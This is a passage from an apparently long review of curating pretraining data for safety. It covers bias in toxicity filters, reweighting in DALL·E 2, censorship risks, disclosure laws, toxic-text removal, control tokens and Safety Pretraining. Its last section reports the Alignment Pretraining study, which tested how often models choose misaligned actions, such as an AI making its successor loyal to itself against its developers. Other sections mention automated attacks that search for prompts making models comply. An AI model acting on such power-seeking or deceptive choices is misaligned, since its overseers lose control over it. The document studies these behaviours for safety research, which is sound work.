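| Hatebase slur list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (a public classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
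| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful content systematically make women rarer in the data. The pattern is clear for the C4 list, Dolma's classifier and profanity-check, but the differences for Perspective are negligible. The overall effect is small, far smaller than the imbalance already present on the web. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and, by the figures in the table, 21.2% after filtering with the C4 list. The much stricter quality filter based on OpenWebText, a collection of pages recommended by Reddit users, raises their share to 24.7%.

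Averages can hide larger losses for particular people. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, but was not among the five most common in the full sample. "Model" was among the most common occupations of the post-colonial women whose mentions were removed. Much of the gap between men and women seems to come from removing sexual material, which many developers do on purpose. The study covers only people well known enough to be in the database, so it cannot measure how filters treat writing by or about anyone else.

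The choice of filter also matters, because filters differ in what they flag as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. The five most frequently matched terms on the Hatebase list included "slave" and even "married to".

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues extended this work to words for groups, such as nationalities and "transgender". They ran four filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen a deployed chatbot's inputs and outputs, on roughly 300,000 sentences from the same crawl. The C4 word list flagged 77% of the sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 49% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender). It flagged 61% of sentences mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. All three guardrails also flagged transgender mentions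 more often than cisgender ones, while the Hatebase list and Dolma's classifier flagged them slightly less often.

The team calculated these percentages only among sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so a higher percentage does not necessarily mean that more sentences were removed. For example, out of 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, the filters might flag 100 about group A, including 77 that match the word list, and 200 about group B, including 98 that match it. The list's rate is then 77% for group A and 49% for group B, even though it removes more sentences about group B. The percentages therefore cannot show that the filters remove sentences about transgender people more often than sentences about others. The same problem affects the most striking result, that the C4 list flagged 99% of the Central American mentions. The rate is probably that high because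 many of those sentences came from a narrow range of sexual pages.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged, including one flagged by Dolma's classifier that explained how to examine a wart. The team had deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so the error rate on ordinary web text could be quite different. The students' reasons also conflicted, as they wanted to remove some adverts for sex workers as demeaning but keep others because removing them would make the workers invisible.

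Neither study trained a model on the filtered text, so they show what filters remove but not how much the removal changes a model's behaviour.

### Reweighting what is left

OpenAI did see such a change in DALL·E 2, its image generator of 2022. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data. It set the filters to catch nearly all of them, and they removed about 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless. For the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on the unfiltered data drew more men than women, while one trained on the filtered data drew almost only men. Filtering had made the word "woman" 14% rarer in the captions and "man" 6% rarer. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the filters themselves might be biased.

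The company corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, leaving two thirds cats and one third dogs. Doubling the loss on every dog picture restores the balance, because it has the same effect as showing each one twice.

Real images do not come in two neat categories, so OpenAI calculated the weights in three steps:

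1. It drew equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained a classifier to guess which dataset each image came from.
2. For every image in the filtered dataset, it divided the classifier's probability for "unfiltered" by its probability for "filtered".
3. It multiplied the image's training loss by the result.

In the example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so a dog picture has a 0.6 probability of coming from the unfiltered set and gets a weight of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A cat picture gets a weight of 0.75. Each dog picture therefore counts twice as much as each cat picture, which restores the even split in the unfiltered data.

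The classifier must be fairly weak for this to work. A perfect one would recognise exactly which images the filter removes. The images that the filter keeps would all get the same weight, since each is in both datasets, and the imbalance would remain. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that could recognise only broad categories.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values, and the model's output on the biased examples was much closer to the unfiltered model's. The method corrects only the imbalance that the filter added, so the bias of the original data remains. It also cannot recover what was distinctive about the removed images. If it were applied to C4, each surviving document labelled as African American English would need about 1.6 times the weight of a white-aligned one, based on Dodge and colleagues' removal rates.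 This would also amplify the lyrics and corporate imitations among those documents.

A more precise filter avoids some of this loss. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company loosened its broad filters for DALL·E 3 and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual content and hateful images, partly to reduce the bias against images of women. By default, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who were white, young and female, so removing less data did not by itself produce balanced output.

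### The same tools in a censor's hands

A method that removes hate speech can also remove criticism of a government. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make AI models safer are unintentionally building tools for censors, because the methods work equally well whoever decides what counts as harmful. They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies filter politically "problematic" information from their training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. They also describe an indirect effect of state censorship on Western models, which show some self-censorship when users write in simplified Chinese because so much of the available text in that script has already been censored. Filtering keeps knowledge out of a model altogether, which is why it appeals both to censors and to people worried about weapons.

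The best reply is that censors do not depend on safety research. Ball and Hackemann themselves rate filtering pretraining data as needing more computing and deeper access than any other method of controlling a model. A government with that much power over developers can use crude keyword lists or ban foreign models, as China does. Giving up safety filters would deprive users of protection and leave censors with most of their tools. Ball and Hackemann largely accept this. They oppose stopping the research and call for competing models, independent audits and public tests for suppressed information.

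The reply is less convincing for subtle censorship. A keyword list can remove the name of a massacre, but removing a point of view requires a classifier that can recognize a text's argument, and research on safety filters makes such classifiers better and cheaper. Because the software may be identical, an auditor can distinguish a hate filter from a political one only by examining what it removes.

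### What developers have to disclose

Current disclosure laws give auditors little information about filtering. Since August 2, 2025, the EU has required developers of new models to publish a summary of their training content, as Blankvoort and colleagues explain. But the summary's section on filtering concerns illegal content, and much hateful and sexual text is legal.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, covers more kinds of filtering. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data and for what purpose. A developer could probably comply by stating that it had filtered the data to improve quality and safety.

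Neither law would have made the C4 audit possible, because Dodge and colleagues needed the removed documents as well as the remaining ones. If a developer released the filter, an auditor without those documents could still run it on test sentences, as the two recent studies did. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers who release a word list also report how often it flags text about different groups. Neither the EU nor California requires developers to publish the removed text, the filter or the flag rates.

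## What removing toxic text does to a model

Several experiments have found that removing toxic text from training data makes a model produce less of it. It also makes the model worse at recognising toxicity and, in most tests, slightly worse at unrelated tasks. Some researchers therefore argue that developers should leave toxic text in and suppress toxic output later.

### Cleaner text, cleaner output

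The usual test of toxic output comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The team cut 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and had models continue each first half 25 times. Perspective scored each continuation for toxicity, and a model failed a prompt if at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or higher. This standard is so demanding that a model with 3% toxic continuations, spread evenly over the prompts, would fail 53% of the prompts (1 − 0.97²⁵).

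GPT-2 failed 48% of the harmless prompts and 88% of the toxic ones. When Gehman and colleagues continued its training on a small set of non-toxic web documents, the failure rates fell to 23% and 59%. Continuing its training on toxic documents instead raised them to 77% and 96%. Preventing the original model from writing any word on a list of obscenities helped much less than the non-toxic training (43% and 81%). Training on clean text did not prevent failures, since a model that they describe as trained only on Wikipedia still failed 44% of the harmless prompts and 82% of the toxic ones.

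In that experiment, GPT-2 had already learned from unfiltered text. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, filtered the data before training. The team, at the AI company Cohere, wrote short hateful statements and placed them after the opening text of each document. They measured the probability that an existing 1.5-billion-parameter model assigned to each statement. A racist slogan is more probable after a racist article than after a recipe, so they marked documents for removal when the probability was high.

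Together with a word list, this method removed 3.7% of the corpus. Models with 355 million parameters produced less toxic text when trained on the remaining documents than when trained on the full corpus or on a corpus filtered with the word list alone. The filter worked despite poor precision. Eleven employees labelled a sample and judged 9% of the documents marked for removal to be harmful and 83% to be harmless. Of the documents marked to be kept, they judged 0.7% to be harmful.

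The filtered models did slightly worse on two standard language tests. Ngo and colleagues suspected that this was because 2.3% of the examples in one test contained words from the blocklist, and a model that has seen more abuse in training predicts abuse better. But when they removed such examples from both tests, a small model trained on word-filtered text still trailed its unfiltered counterpart by almost the same margin, which does not support their explanation. The gap was nearly 3 percentage points on LAMBADA, where a model has to predict the last word of a passage from a story.

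### Producing toxicity and recognising it

Longpre and colleagues measured this trade-off on their 1.5-billion-parameter models. They scored every document in C4 for toxicity with Perspective and trained five models, each with documents above a different threshold removed. They also trained one model on C4 filtered with the original word list, and another on C4 without its least toxic documents.

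The table's two prompt columns give the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. The last two columns give the average change from the unfiltered model.

| Documents removed from C4 | Text kept | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | 88% | 50% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
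| None | 100% | 85% | 42% | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 84% | 42% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | 81% | 40% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 71% | 35% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | 65% | 30% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 55% | 20% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Containing a listed word | 79% | 75% | 32% | −1.8% | not given |

The strictest filter more than halved the failure rate on harmless prompts, but it also had the largest drawbacks. The word list reduced toxic output about as much as filtering at a Perspective threshold of 0.7, but it removed 50% more text.

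Longpre and colleagues tested recognition by fine-tuning every model on labelled examples and measuring how reliably it ranked toxic texts above harmless ones. The fine-tuning did not fully make up for what the filter had removed. The loss under the strictest filter came mainly from DynaHate, a collection of examples designed to fool classifiers. The score on its hardest set dropped from 84.2 to 75.6 out of 100, while the score on ToxiGen, a set of harmless and subtly toxic statements about minorities, fell by less than one point. A strictly filtered model might therefore seem adequate on one test of hate speech and do badly on another.

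Removing the least toxic text gave the best scores for recognising toxicity on all four tests. Longpre and colleagues recommend this for models that will work on moderation. They also suggest that developers in general should favour recognition during pretraining, since methods applied afterwards can reduce toxic output.

The smallest differences in the table may be due to chance. The unfiltered C4 model appears twice in the published results, and its two scores on a single recognition test differ by as much as 1.9 points. But its averages over the four tests differ by only about 0.1, so the steady decline in average recognition as the filter gets stricter is probably not due to chance.

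### Toxic text or simply less text

Every filter in the table also shrank the corpus, which may explain the drop in question answering. Training a model on a random 61% of C4 would help separate the effect of having less data from the effect of removing toxic text.

Longpre and colleagues found that removing the 27% of C4 that a classifier rated lowest in quality improved question answering by 1.2%, whereas removing the most toxic 24% made it 2.0% worse. Even a quality filter that discarded more than half the text improved question answering slightly, so the amount of text removed cannot fully explain the harm from toxicity filtering. Documents in C4 that Perspective rates as toxic are 2.5 times as long as the average document, and books tend to be both toxic and well written. A toxicity filter therefore removes a lot of long, well-written prose, and losing that prose may hurt question answering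 more than losing the toxic language itself.

Quality filtering increased toxic output by 7 to 11%. Removing the highest-quality text increased it by about as much, and the researchers could not explain why.

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled comparison in *IF-GUIDE*, replacing each removed document with clean text so that the amount of training data stayed the same. They trained four models with 160 million to about one billion parameters, each on one billion tokens of web text repeated four times. Filtering with a toxicity classifier cut the share of prompts that the models continued with toxic text from 56–59% to 30–36%. The models predicted ordinary web text as well as before, but all four did worse, by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points, on LAMBADA, which tests word prediction in passages from novels. Filtering therefore made the models slightly worse at predicting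 stories, even with the amount of text held constant.

### The case for leaving some toxic text in

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a moderate amount of toxic text in pretraining data makes it easier for developers to suppress a model's toxic output afterward.

Their argument concerns a model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer while processing a text. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, and activations that lie further along the direction indicate more of the concept. Models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so some of the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j, where v is a direction of length 1:

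entanglement of i = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

A concept entangled with others is hard to suppress without side effects. Suppose the direction for toxicity overlaps by 0.8 with the direction for medical vocabulary. Shifting the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also shifts them 8 units away from medical vocabulary. With an overlap of 0.4, that second shift is only 4 units.

Li and colleagues first tested the hypothesis that concepts become more entangled when they are rare in the training data on a tiny network that had to represent 12 kinds of sequence in 4 dimensions. Some overlap is unavoidable with so few dimensions, and the lowest possible average entanglement is √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)), or 0.43. The common sequences had an entanglement of about 0.8. The rare ones started higher and approached that level as the team added more examples.

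The team then trained versions of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model design from the Allen Institute for AI, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its lack of restraint. They kept the amount of C4 text fixed, varied the 4chan share from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, and trained on each mixture twice. Simple classifiers for detecting toxicity from parts of a model's activations were on average about one percentage point more accurate for the 25% model than for the model trained without 4chan posts. More importantly for the argument, the 25% model had more parts where the classifiers were especially accurate.

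Those parts are useful for steering, a technique that shifts activations away from the toxic direction as the model generates text. Without steering, toxic output rose as the 4chan share of the training data increased from 0 to 20%, but with steering it fell until the share reached 10% and then rose. Even at 25%, the steered model was less toxic than a steered one trained without 4chan data.

The next table compares the clean model with the 10% model. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and loss is measured on ordinary web text. Preference training here means direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better one in each pair more likely.

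| Treatment | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
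| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The evidence is strongest for preference training and weak steering, which left the 10% model clearly less toxic than the clean model on both tests, at almost the same loss. Fine-tuning made little difference. Strong steering raises the 10% model's loss more than the clean model's, so a fair comparison has to match the losses. The 10% model with medium steering (loss 2.85) does much better on ToxiGen than the clean model with strong steering (loss 2.88), but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. The 10% model's lowest toxicity scores, 2.6 and 7.1, came with a loss of 3.23. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, a rise in loss from 2.60 to 3.23 means the model typically gives the correct next token about half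 as much probability.

The same problem affects a test of resistance to attack, in which Li and colleagues used an automated method to find prompts that made the strongly steered models produce harmful answers. The method succeeded in 38.5% of cases for the 10% model and 46% for the clean model. With only 200 prompts, that gap could easily be due to chance, and steering had impaired the 10% model more than the clean one.

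It is also unclear how far the result applies outside this experiment. All the models had about one billion parameters and trained on at most 26 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what current models use. Posts from 4chan have a distinctive style, so the models may have learned a clear direction for "sounds like 4chan", which would be less useful against politely worded prejudice. Perspective, which has the biases described earlier, scored all the output.

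Even if the result applies to large models, leaving the web unfiltered differs from adding 10% 4chan. Mendu and colleagues classed about 4% of Common Crawl pages as toxic and only 0.2% as toxic for hate or violence. The smallest non-zero share that Li and colleagues tested, 5%, gave part of the benefit after preference training, but these experiments don't show whether 0.2% would. For a developer who publishes a base model, the untreated scores matter most, and the 4chan text only made those worse.

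### Training against toxic text

Developers could also keep toxic text in the corpus and train the model not to reproduce it. Coalson and colleagues do this with IF-Guide, which is based on influence functions. Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how its behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more.

The method first needs a sample of toxic continuations. From these it calculates g_toxic, the direction in which the weights would have to move to make such continuations more probable. It calculates g_safe in the same way from harmless continuations and subtracts it, because otherwise punctuation and words like "the" would get high scores. Each token in the training data then receives a score:

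score = (g_toxic − g_safe) · (−H⁻¹∇L)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on that token, and −H⁻¹∇L approximates how learning the token would move the weights. H describes the curvature of the loss and accounts for how some changes to the weights affect the loss more than others. A high score means that learning the token would push the model towards toxic continuations and away from harmless ones.

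Simply removing the documents with the most influence on toxic output worked poorly. In an early version without the correction for harmless text, removing up to 10% of the corpus reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the corpus reduced it by a third but made the model much worse at predicting text. IF-Guide therefore works on individual tokens. It selects high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the corpus, and reverses the training signal for them:

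loss = −Σ log p(other tokens) + λ × Σ log p(selected tokens)

The first part rewards the model for predicting ordinary text. The second penalises it for giving probability to the selected tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The table shows results for Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

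| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity on web text | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Word filter | 45% | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Toxicity filter | 36% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 43% | 19.1 | 54.4% |
| Steering the output with a second model | 14% | not given | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.2 | 46.4% |

IF-Guide reduced toxic output far more than filtering did, but the resulting model predicted ordinary text worse than an untreated model less than half its size, which had a perplexity of 20.8. Prediction also suffered more in the larger models in the study. Coalson and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of training data and expect the method to scale well, but they did not train large models from scratch to check. When they applied the same penalty to existing models in a short round of further training, toxic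 output fell by a similar factor and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. For now, IF-Guide is therefore more attractive as a way to fix models after pretraining than as a replacement for filtering.

The choice of classifier also made IF-Guide look more effective, because Detoxify both selected the toxic examples and scored the results. IF-Guide's lead was smaller with a different classifier, trained to detect implicit prejudice. By that measure, 23% of prompts had a toxic continuation with IF-Guide, compared with 41% with the toxicity filter and 56% with the untreated model.

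Coalson and colleagues also found a direction in the IF-Guide model's activations that suppresses toxic output. When they pushed the activations the opposite way, at least one continuation of every prompt was toxic. The model had evidently learned to produce toxic text as well as to avoid it, which makes sense, since it has to identify where an insult would come next to make that insult improbable. Anyone with access to the weights could undo the suppression this way.

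### Unfiltered text and very large models

Research on quality filters poses a broader challenge to filtering. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared raw Common Crawl with five filtered versions. The filters selected for English, common English words, a lack of repetition, or broader measures of quality, and kept between 2% and 50% of the text. The researchers started with a sample of 670 million tokens and trained models of different sizes for increasing lengths of time, often repeating the data many times. They then compared the lowest loss that models could reach when trained on each version, regardless of how much computation that took.

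The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the five filtered versions than with the unfiltered text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered text than with any filtered version. Adding documents whose words were in random order even helped the large models, and adding random strings of letters did them little harm.

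Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can handle bad text with components that do not interfere with those it uses for good text, while a small model has to use the same components for both. They prove a version of this for a much simpler mathematical model. They expect false statements to be more harmful than gibberish, but found few of them. In a search for pages related to exam questions in four subjects, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one.

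The researchers estimate that unfiltered text would overtake one common filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations for the full 240 trillion tokens of their version of Common Crawl. No developer can yet train at that scale, which is 2,000 times the researchers' figure for the largest current training runs. The estimate is extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. Reflection AI also found that larger models do best with a looser quality cutoff, but the company still removed a great deal of text.

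None of the five filters targets toxicity, and the study did not include post-training. More importantly, a model's loss on ordinary text is a poor guide to how it will respond to a hostile prompt. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, adding 10% 4chan text raised the loss only from 2.60 to 2.62, but raised the toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 31 to 46. If large models keep bad text from interfering with good text, as Mohri and colleagues propose, they can still write abuse when given the right prompt.

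## Labelling, rewriting and counterbalancing harmful text

Deleting toxic text makes a model less likely to write it but worse at recognising it. Several teams have therefore tried to keep the text, or at least its subject matter, and change what the model learns from it by labelling it, rewriting it, or adding documents that show the behaviour they want. In direct comparisons, these methods have usually changed a model's tendencies more than deletion did. However, they mostly leave the knowledge in the model, and almost all the evidence comes from small models.

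Suppose a cooking forum contains the comment "Thanks for the recipe. Only an idiot would use margarine." A filter would delete it. The alternatives would produce something like this:

| Treatment | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Toxicity label | toxicity: 0.8 Thanks for the recipe. Only an idiot would use margarine. |
| Control token | *good* Thanks for the recipe. *bad* Only an idiot would use margarine. |
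| Rewrite | One reader thanked the author but insulted people who use margarine. Remarks like that drive newcomers away from a forum. |
| Added document | The original comment, plus a new one elsewhere in the corpus: "I'd use butter here, but margarine works too." |

The words in italics stand for special tokens, which developers add to the model's vocabulary and use only as markers.

### Labels and control tokens

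In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of label. MEDA attaches a toxicity score from Perspective to the text, as in the table. INST puts a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before the text. Li and colleagues explain that, to get non-toxic output, the developer begins the prompt with "toxicity: 0" or "This is a non-toxic post:". The model then continues with the kind of text that followed such labels in training. MEDA reduced the probability of toxic output by 54% and INST by 61%, with no loss on five language benchmarks.

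Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used control tokens, a method known as conditional training. They scored every sentence with a toxicity classifier and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it, depending on whether the score passed a threshold. An ordinary model learns the overall probability of a text, which mixes polite and abusive writing in the proportions of the corpus:

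p(text) = p(good) × p(text | good) + p(bad) × p(text | bad)

Conditional training teaches the model p(text | good) and p(text | bad) separately, and the developer generates text only from p(text | good). The model can still learn grammar, facts and what insults look like from the sentences marked "bad".

Korbak and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and had each one write 4,096 short texts without a prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the one trained with markers. Training with markers, or conditional training, also reduced toxicity more than filtering did, and it reduced general ability less. On the word-prediction test LAMBADA, the model with markers did slightly better than the ordinary one, while the filtered model did worse. The team repeated the documents left after filtering to reach the same number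 of training tokens, so a shortage of text does not explain the filtered model's lower score.

The markers worked best when they were present from the start of training. In a second task, the team marked sentences that contained personal information, such as names and addresses. The model produced about 1.3 such items per 1,000 characters when the markers were present throughout training, 1.8 when they were present only in the second half, and 2.3 when they were present only in the last tenth.

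Conditional training did not make the models safe against determined users. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that would provoke bad output, and the prompts were still getting more effective after ten rounds. The models were also tiny by current standards, but Google used the idea at a much larger scale in PaLM 2, its main language model of 2023. According to Korbak and colleagues, Google got good results on toxicity after marking only a fraction of the data.

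### Safety Pretraining, component by component

The most elaborate combination of these methods is *Safety Pretraining*, which produced a model of 1.7 billion parameters called SafeLM. The team, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, gave each web document a risk score from 0 (safe) to 5 and treated it accordingly:

- They left documents with a score of 0 unchanged.
- Llama 3.1, in its 8-billion-parameter version, rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 to add context and explain the risks. It used 12 formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures, and produced about 100 billion tokens.
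- They turned documents with scores of 4 or 5 into conversations in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why.
- They turned those conversations into articles about the ethics of the request, which they called moral education.
- They scattered a warning tag through unsafe passages, at 5% of the token positions.

One of the team's examples shows the risk of rewriting. The original text is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. According to the page, the picture shows three Black victims, and such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks a parent about a picture of "some people hanging from trees", and the parent explains that lynchings were connected to racism. The excerpt the team printed from this conversation omits the town, the year and the number of victims, and adds trees that the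 original page does not mention. A model trained only on such rewrites would learn the moral judgement but might get the history wrong.

The warning tag is useful mainly with SafeBeam, a method of generating text that keeps several possible continuations of a reply. At each step, SafeBeam discards the half for which the model is most likely to produce the warning tag next, then continues with the most probable of the rest.

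To measure what each component contributed, the team trained a series of models, each with more of the components than the last. Every model then had the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Almost none of the models complied with harmful requests at that point, but differences appeared after the team fine-tuned them on harmless school maths problems, which tends to make a model refuse less often. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model complied with after the maths training.

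| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Plus rewrites | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Plus warning tags | about 8% | about −12 |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe than training on raw text. The team thinks this is because a model that has never seen harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. They describe moral education as the most valuable addition, but in their figures it had the smallest effect of the four. This may be partly because it came last in the list of datasets and could only improve on the results of the others. The last figure appears to depend on SafeBeam as well as on the tags. Adding tags only during fine-tuning left the success rate at about 30%,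 which supports the finding of Korbak and colleagues that such markers work better in pretraining.

The experiment does not show why the rewrites help. Llama 3.1 had already received safety training, so 100 billion tokens of its writing may have passed on some of its caution along with the added context. A control in which the same model rewrote harmless documents in the same formats would help separate the two explanations.

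### When to start

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, tests whether a model should train on ordinary safe text before the rewrites and refusals. The researchers trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. Some models received the other material from the start, while the rest began with safe documents only and received it after 20% of training, after 60%, or never.

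The best starting point depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the model trained only on safe documents was the least safe. After fine-tuning on maths, starting at 20% gave the best protection. With SafeBeam, including the material and its warning tags from the beginning was generally best, probably because the model then had longer to learn what the tag meant. However, models using SafeBeam were better at resisting an automated attack that searches for strings of characters that make a model comply if they had started at 20% or 60%.

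An early start did not harm general ability. Average scores on seven benchmarks were 37.2% for the model that started immediately, 36.7% and 35.6% for the later starts, and 36.1% for the model trained only on safe text. Models with an early start were also slightly more willing to answer harmless requests.

A developer who controls how the model generates text therefore has reason to start immediately. A developer who publishes the weights cannot make users run SafeBeam and might do better to wait until 20%. The case for waiting is weak, though, because the error bars in the safety results come from sampling each model's answers several times and do not measure variation between pretraining runs. Starting earlier also means more safety material in total, but safety did not rise steadily with the amount, so timing probably has a separate effect.

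### Removing stories about bad AI or adding stories about good AI

The web contains many stories, news articles and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on this text might learn to behave the same way when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea and directly compared negative and positive curation.

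The team trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on unfiltered text. For the second, the team used a blocklist to remove general discussion of AI and unflattering mentions of characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The blocklist matched 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the team repeated other documents to make up the difference. The other two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training data. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems that misbehaved, and the other's described systems that behaved well under pressure. The documents included news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction.

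Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents per question. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action, which served the AI against its developers' wishes.

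| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering reduced misaligned choices by 14 to 18 percentage points, and adding good examples reduced them by 34 to 36. Doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. The good examples also worked on questions the team had written no documents for, so the model had learned something more general than answers to particular questions.

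The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned is weaker. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the answers in both orders, so a model that ignored the content would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. The unfiltered model's rates of 45% and 40% are not far below that, so it may have had little preference either way. Adding more stories about bad AI also made no difference on the questions without matching documents.

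The comparison also favours the added documents because they resemble the test. They often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and explains why it chose another, while the filtered model's training data included almost nothing about AI in such situations. Two-option questions measure which described action a model prefers, and a system that carries out long tasks with real tools might behave differently.

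Much of the benefit remained after post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same 2.15 million example conversations, followed by preference training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. But the safety examples in this post-training mainly covered toxic language and dangerous requests. A company that trained its models specifically against deception and power-seeking might narrow the gap.

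After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI was also less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Li and colleagues similarly found that some toxic text in pretraining makes toxicity easier to suppress later. But in the first study, some of the harm remained when the stories were added only near the end of pretraining, so the result is not a reason to add them.

Developers may not have to train a new model from scratch to use this method. Tice and colleagues took a finished base model and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them from the documents about well-behaved AI. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. The late version used less than a tenth as much synthetic text.

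The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were present throughout pretraining, and to 47% when the team added them late. The model trained with the documents throughout dropped from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. The models given the documents late avoided most of these drops but lost 6 points on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge. Each model was trained only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Filtering lowered the average score by about 1 point.

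Models can become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, and the team found that the good examples in the documents added to pretraining did not prevent this.

### Newer variants

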